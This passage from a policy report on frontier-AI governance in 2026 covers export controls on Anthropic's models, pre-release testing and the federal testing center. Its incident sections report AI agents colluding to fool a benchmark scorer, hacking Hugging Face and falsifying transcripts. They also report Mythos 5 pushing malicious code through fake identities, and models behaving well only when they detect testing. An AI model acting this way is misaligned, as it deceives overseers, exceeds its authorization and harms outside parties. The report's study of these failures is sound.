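Governments wrote export controls to stop goods and know-how from leaving their countries. Commerce had applied them to the chips that run AI, but never to the public's use of a model. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular activity, effective immediately. Commerce can send such a letter without first publishing a draft or inviting comments.

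Lawyers soon asked whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports," in which someone releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A person who uses a hosted model like Fable 5 receives its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and that the bureau treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

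Commerce could reply that enough answers would let a foreign laboratory copy the model through distillation. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules do not count sharing ordinary finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backward from it to the source code. The regulation Commerce cited was also a poor fit, because it deals with military-intelligence uses and a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries.

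*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), written before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build attack software might count as technology. But to justify banning every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

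The legal case was weak, but that made no difference on June 12 because Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by keeping the models online while it argued. The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian developers had lost access. It sued on June 23, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A government can therefore get most of what it wants from such an order before a judge reviews it.

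### No published standard and no hearing

The June 12 order showed that a government regulating after release can get a hosted model off the market quickly, even when hundreds of millions of people have access to it. Deciding whether to remove the model was harder than removing it, which took less than five hours from when the letter arrived.

The Commerce Department had no published test for when a model was too dangerous to sell. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two it might have used. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks whether a model gives an adversary something that isn't already available elsewhere. Under a capability-based test, it acts whenever a model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's defense depends on the incremental-risk test, since its main argument is that weaker models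 could produce everything in Amazon's report. That argument is irrelevant under the capability-based test, but that test would let the government restrict nearly any model, because so many have some sensitive ability.

Hoefer thinks the case for the broader test is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Anthropic's argument also has a gap. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, published on the forum LessWrong, replies that a weaker model may recognize a flaw when shown the right piece of code, yet be unable to find it unaided in a large program with few false alarms. Matching Fable 5 on a few known flaws therefore doesn't establish how much of the underlying model a bypass might open up. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, the filters were the main barrier between the public and the abilities Anthropic had called too dangerous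 to release, so officials had good reason to want any hole in the filters examined quickly.

That would justify an urgent investigation, and perhaps a short suspension during it, but not keeping the reasons from the company that had to make the repair. The government also couldn't reasonably demand filters that nobody can bypass, which officials reportedly did at one stage. Anthropic says that probably no developer can build such filters, and that requiring them of everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government eventually accepted a filter that blocked one technique almost all the time, which suggests that its real standard was lower than the one it had asked for.

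The decision also had few checks. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that none needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, but when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. His answer did not establish that anyone in government had tested the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic had no hearing, and no official had to publish findings that an outsider could check.

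Many of the harshest critics of the restrictions wanted more oversight of AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that the administration had created a de facto licensing system, and the worst kind, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to depend on the product. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, had accepted the June 2 order as better than nothing. But in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he called the new practice of deciding access case by case and in private "maximally terrible." He blamed it partly on people who had spent years opposing any preparation, which left officials with no better procedure when they became alarmed. Anthropic repeated in its June 12 statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on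 technical facts.

Anthropic has since started work on part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would at least let a company and a government argue over the same criteria. But the companies drafting it would also be subject to it, and a government would still have to decide when to act.

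### Selective treatment or security?

Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company. When the export controls arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and said they showed why the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a real security rule would have applied to other models that produced the same results. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called the move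 "simply cartoonish." Ball said he couldn't tell whether it was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security.

The administration denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The GPT-5.6 request two weeks later is the best evidence for this account, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the White House. Mowshowitz, a critic of the policy, took the request as a sign that the aim was not simply to cripple Anthropic.

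The request to OpenAI does not prove that security was the motive for restricting Anthropic. By then critics had spent two weeks accusing the government of singling out one company, so officials also had a political reason to restrict another. They also treated the companies differently. OpenAI got a polite request before launch, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and the threat of prosecution. The government would say that OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic did not, and if Sacks's account of the calls is accurate, that explains much of the difference. Security worries probably drove the decision, while months of hostility made officials less patient and less willing to believe Anthropic's explanation. Even if the motive was sound, outsiders cannot confirm it, because there was no published threshold against which to compare the two models.

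Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Even AISI lost access to the two models while evaluating them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls have repeatedly pushed buyers toward foreign alternatives for products ranging from night-vision equipment to encryption. He also doubts that a technical patch ever fixes a problem for good.

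Holding back GPT-5.6 was much less disruptive, because no business relied on it yet and the delay lasted only about two weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of such a delay do little harm, since a developer needs some of that time for other preparations anyway. He would worry about delays of several months, because he puts the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months. The delay also applied only to customers, so OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 internally and working on its successor.

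### The same order and open weights

Neither restriction would have worked on a model whose weights were already public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) makes this point about acting after release in general. Export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The law can therefore restrict a company that keeps control of its model more easily than one that publishes the weights, even though publication is harder to reverse.

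Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. The model belongs to a Chinese family that people can run on their own machines. Mowshowitz thinks Washington could stop most American use of such models by pressuring companies with a presence in the US, but could not stop a determined person from running one at home or renting a server in China. In June he expected open models to match Mythos within about a year.

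## Is a check just before release early enough?

In the second week of July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, hundreds of AI agents that the company was testing broke into another company's systems. The agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which CAISI had just tested, and one that was still internal. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents internally and needed nobody's approval to do so.

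Many people who want a required check think that just before release is too late for it. By then the company's staff may have used the model for weeks, thieves have had a chance to steal it, and it may already have helped to build its successor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but mistakes in the benchmark gave many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents discovered one another while looking for ways to cheat. About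 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents' aim was to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others falsified parts of the record of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for any inspector because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

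The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions.

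The activity that led to the break-in began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If the law had required OpenAI to look for such behavior and report it, someone might have had two months to step in before July. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so ordinary liability could probably deal with this incident. Hugging Face knows who was responsible, and OpenAI can pay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about a more capable group of agents that behaves just as badly. He thinks within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess about future capabilities,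 but liability would be far less useful if he is right.

### Mythos 5 and the AISI test

Two weeks later, something similar happened at AISI in Britain. The institute was testing seven models on a security challenge in a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure everything the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, including ten in which an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

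In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed it on July 28.

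AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, badly configured instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people on the internet, because evaluators hadn't previously thought they needed to.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in simulation for AISI to test a possible defense of the model, that it thought the whole internet was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators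 to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic ran its own study. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models are better trained or more aware of being tested. A regulator would need to know which, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any check.

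All this became known seven weeks after Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Before launch, testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards to find out what a user could make the shared underlying model do. Such tests reveal little about what the model might do without being asked.

### When the test is the dangerous part

Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and there were others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and staff found it in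 August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

This complicates the case for an earlier check, because requiring more tests before internal use creates more chances for a test to go wrong. Such a rule would also have to set conditions for the tests. AISI's new practices suggest what these might be. The institute now has to justify giving an agent internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

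The AISI and Anthropic cases largely support the objection that these are ordinary security measures and no gate is needed, because those agents could not have reached anyone without an internet connection. The objection is weaker in the OpenAI case, because the company had tried to keep its agents apart and they found a way around the barriers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

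Existing rules cover the period before release poorly. Many statutes are ambiguous about what counts as "deployment", and Kwon and Casper identified two other gaps in the American and European rules of 2025. A single assessment goes out of date as staff keep changing the model, and officials may know too little about an internal system to ask the right questions.

### How a release-only rule can reward secrecy

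If a check applies only at release, a company can avoid it by not releasing the model. An unreleased model still has commercial value, because its developer can use it to write software, run research and train the next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that expected a long or unpredictable review might reasonably keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one that was sure to pass. This incentive is strongest for the most dangerous models, because they are the most likely to fail.

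*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

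OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the problem with a release-only rule more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility started in training and included its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Outsiders can't check most of what Mills's sources said, but Anthropic did not dispute that the risk begins before release.

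A company can also profit from a model without releasing it. Mills describes a plan in which developers would keep their strongest models and offer products built with them in fields such as science and mathematics. An unreleased Claude model has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Under this plan the public would get some of the benefits, but outside researchers couldn't examine the models for faults, and a regulator that checked models only before release might never check them.

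Commercial pressure gives frontier developers some reason to release their models rather than keep them in-house. They have investors to satisfy, and selling access to models is still their main business. A predictable review of two or three weeks probably wouldn't persuade many of them to give up a launch. A longer or less predictable review raises the risk that they will keep models secret, so a strict release gate also needs some rule on internal use.

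### Three earlier checkpoints

Amodei has made one of the most detailed proposals for acting earlier. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a release. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He cited the Hugging Face incident and a drastic speedup in AI progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

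The September essay asked companies to accept outside assessors with access like an employee's, democracies to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. It did not ask anyone to stop training models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the law would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. After Anthropic's experience in June, Amodei also wanted a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

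*Before training.* There is no model to test yet, so this check would mostly examine the company. The company would have to show how it protects its weights from theft, what it expects the new model to be able to do, and how it will contain the model during training. Anthropic carried out a voluntary version when it moved pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Not all of these would have let a thief in, but the number suggests that a determined search can find many problems even at a leading developer. Under a gate, an outside body would decide when the company was ready to start training.

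For a check before internal use, the developer would have to hand over a nearly finished model for testing and show which of its systems the model could reach, how it monitored the model's actions, and who could shut it down. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February is a modest precedent, though Anthropic ran it and a day is a short time to examine a new model. This check would also miss anything a model did during training, and METR's report mentions that OpenAI had incidents at that stage too. A developer would therefore need to monitor its models from the start of training.

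*Before AI research.* The last checkpoint comes before a company uses a new model to improve future ones, which might inherit its flaws. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model for this work. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

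### What a waiting period would do

A simple calculation shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose that building the next model would take 120 days with the help of the current one, and that a newly trained model makes the work *k* times as fast. If the company must wait *W* days before using the new model, the total time in days is:

*W + (120 − W) / k*

The company works at the old speed during the wait and at the new speed afterward. The speeds below are invented for illustration.

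| Speed of work with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 96 days | 99 days | 114 days |
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 105 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 93 days |

When a new model speeds up research only a little, a 14-day wait delays the company by about three days, a small burden that barely slows development. The wait matters much more if AI begins to speed up research dramatically. At ten times the speed, a company with no wait could produce a new generation every 12 days, leaving outsiders almost no time to examine each one. A 90-day wait would keep the interval at about three months. Two weeks is probably enough for a focused set of tests, but investigators needed considerably longer to understand the July incidents.

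The formula assumes that nothing else limits progress. In practice, a shortage of chips or slow experiments would probably reduce the gain from a faster model, and therefore the effect of the wait.

### Cost, intrusion and definitions

A company that voluntarily delays a release loses ground to competitors that don't. Parekh reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In a race that close, a six-week delay is a large sacrifice for one company to make alone. The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 partly to investors. These pressures are a good argument for a rule that covers every frontier developer.

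A domestic rule would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes combining it with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centers and distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Whether it does depends on how long the delays are and how well the controls work. A lead of 6 to 12 months seems large enough to allow a delay of a few weeks per model, but repeated 90-day waits could use up much of it.

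Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions the motives behind Amodei's proposal to slow the race, since Anthropic, where he is chief executive, was winning it at the time. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In his November essay, Amodei does accept that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution. If Karpf is right about the company's motives, that is another reason to give the decision to a public body.

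Checks before training would also intrude further into research than checks before release. A check before release concerns a product the company has chosen to sell, whereas a check before training could require officials to read research plans and judge experiments that may never lead to a product. Developers are protective of this material. OpenAI invited METR to investigate its agents but, on intellectual property grounds, limited it to thirty direct quotations from their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI could spread to research, and this concern applies more strongly to checks before training than to checks before release.

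Lawmakers could reduce the intrusion by limiting the scope of the check. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out universities and most startups. An inspector could also examine a company's security and containment without judging whether its research ideas were good. That would work well enough for the risks of theft and escape, but less well for deciding whether a planned model was too capable to build, because the inspector would then have to understand the research.

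The hardest drafting problem is defining AI self-improvement. Parekh describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no person involved. Parekh thinks the industry is in the second stage. A ban on only the third would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI produced. But a ban on all AI help would cover much of the everyday programming at AI companies.

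Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem because it depends on how capable the new model is, not on how much of the research AI does. But someone must define "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might stay below the threshold through a series of small improvements. Parekh says Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. That would give a regulator a number to use, but post-training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text.

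The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply. Training that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it safer and probably also makes it a better programmer. To enforce the wait, an inspector would have to know which model helped with each experiment and what the experiment was for, and most of that information would be in the company's own logs.

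## What can the US government's testing center do?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small center in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a federal inspector of frontier models. Under its previous name, CAISI, it tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. It can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it can't block a release. Since June, administration officials have also restricted what it may publish.

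### From safety institute to "Super Intelligence"

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and called it the US AI Safety Institute (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress funds the center each year, but no statute establishes it, so the commerce secretary and the president largely decide its duties.

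Trump repealed many of Biden's AI measures within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The institute's employees were mostly still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, and they expected cuts from DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led. According to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), the institute escaped cuts at first because members of Congress objected to them, the technology industry generally supported the institute, and its staff had technical skills. Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

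In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." But the center continued to test models. It got a third name in the fall of 2026, reflecting President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Officials take the campaign seriously, or at least want to appear to. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to air traffic.

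NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, compare American systems with foreign ones, and look for back doors in adversaries' models. They also help industry write voluntary standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. When Biden's officials introduced the institute's leaders, the Commerce Department spoke instead of working in lockstep with allies. It is awkward for the same staff to defend American products abroad and report their flaws.

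The page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center focuses on. These risks come mainly from people misusing a model. The examples do not include agents that misbehave on their own, as OpenAI's did in July, although the center's staff have written on their research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations.

### Money, staff and leadership

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. The report calls the center tiny and mentions staff departures, but gives no headcount.

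The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out, reportedly after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then, so the center had no permanent leader while Washington was working out how to respond to the Hugging Face break-in.

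Even when the center had a director, officials elsewhere made the important decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes who was in charge that June. Lutnick, who had just restricted Anthropic's models, stood beside the president at a summit press conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's camp was in a dispute with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over who should handle AI, though Bessent does not oversee AI testing. Meanwhile, Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington.

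With so little money, the center depends partly on outside help. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and the first result came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas most earlier tests asked models for something openly harmful.

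Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse when a question carried high risk and little benefit, though researchers had expected them to be. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Scale supplied the expertise in building tests and kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training. This division of labor seems sensible, but the first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced, and chemistry is only one of the center's subjects. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any area the government cares about. Scale also sells testing to private companies,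 so the center would have to keep enough expertise of its own to check a contractor's work.

### What the testing agreements provide

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which also builds large models, is not among the five companies.

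NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the center evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out joint research. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That count doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were. NIST said the agreements lead to voluntary improvements in products but gave no examples.

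Developers often give the center versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers measure abilities that filters can hide. A tester who could use only Fable 5, for instance, would learn a good deal about Anthropic's filters but much less about what an attacker might do after getting past them. Testers can then test the finished product separately to see how well the safeguards hold.

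Testing an unprotected model is risky, however. The UK institute had switched off cyber filters when Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company's systems during a safety test, after an outside testing firm's configuration error gave the model internet access. A government center that accepts such models needs isolated computers and staff to watch the tests closely, and it has to pay for both from the same small budget.

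The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. This gives the government an advantage over private testers, because judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon requires knowing what works, and much of that knowledge is secret. The specialists can also make up for some of the center's staff shortage.

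All of this depends on the developers' consent. The administration did not release the agreements when it announced them, so outsiders don't know how much time testers get, what a company may withhold or whether it has to respond to a bad result. If the center finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, but nothing in the published terms requires the developer to delay release.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

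Four weeks after the new agreements, President Trump signed an order that set up another route for testing models and gave most of the work to other agencies. He had canceled a signing on May 21, fearing the policy would weaken the American lead over China. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. An earlier version had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model.

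Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lays out the process:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattack and defense. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." They consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.
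2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, two White House offices and defense officials. NIST is not on this list.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the company's secrets.
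4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

After that, the developer decides when to release the model to everyone else. The order sets no pass mark. The threshold determines which models enter the program, and a model that crosses it is treated as a candidate for early defensive use as well as a possible danger. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is close to the resilience approach of Kapoor and Narayanan, but it also gives defenders earlier access.

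The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though news reports generally described it as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the stage when only those partners have the model. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks would release the model publicly about six weeks after handing it to the government.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The center's voluntary agreements would remain the main federal route for testing such a model. The access period is also tied to a planned release, so a company that kept a model for its own researchers would have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

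The disclaimer in clause 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, but two clauses in section 5 limit the reassurance this gives developers. One preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. The other provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if the government kept its model for longer than 30 days.

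*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the first reactions to the order. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models," which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had belatedly realized it needed to rebuild what it had hastily dismantled. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that it gave the NSA director enough discretion for the government to use the process against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. The export controls that followed within two weeks suggest that Londoño was right about the danger of vague standards, although the controls came from a different office.

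The order doesn't penalize companies for staying out, but lawyers at the firm Skadden advised developers to prepare for the process. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), they warned that a company that declined might find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help or become a trusted partner for early access to models. They added that staff who dealt with a classified benchmark might need security clearances, which are probably easier for a large company to arrange than for a small one.

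### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and it briefed companies three days later. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those that met officials, and says the White House announced no agreements afterward. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft beforehand, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

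Little else is public. The order requires the benchmark to be secret, and the threshold is also classified. The framework, which explains how the program works, is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would learn the details. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the framework.

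It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, made this distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders of the secrecy told the same outlet that the document would keep changing with the technology, but an agency can revise a document after publishing it.

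Smaller developers have the most to lose. A developer that officials haven't briefed must decide whether to join a program whose terms it can't read, and may not know whether its next model is likely to be covered. Outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike, and the main suspicion about its handling of Anthropic in June was that it didn't. The framework may also have left out open models, which are the hardest to recall. The Daily Signal reported in August that officials were considering extending the framework to them, which suggests that the first version dealt mainly with closed models.

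### Testing, publishing and forbidding

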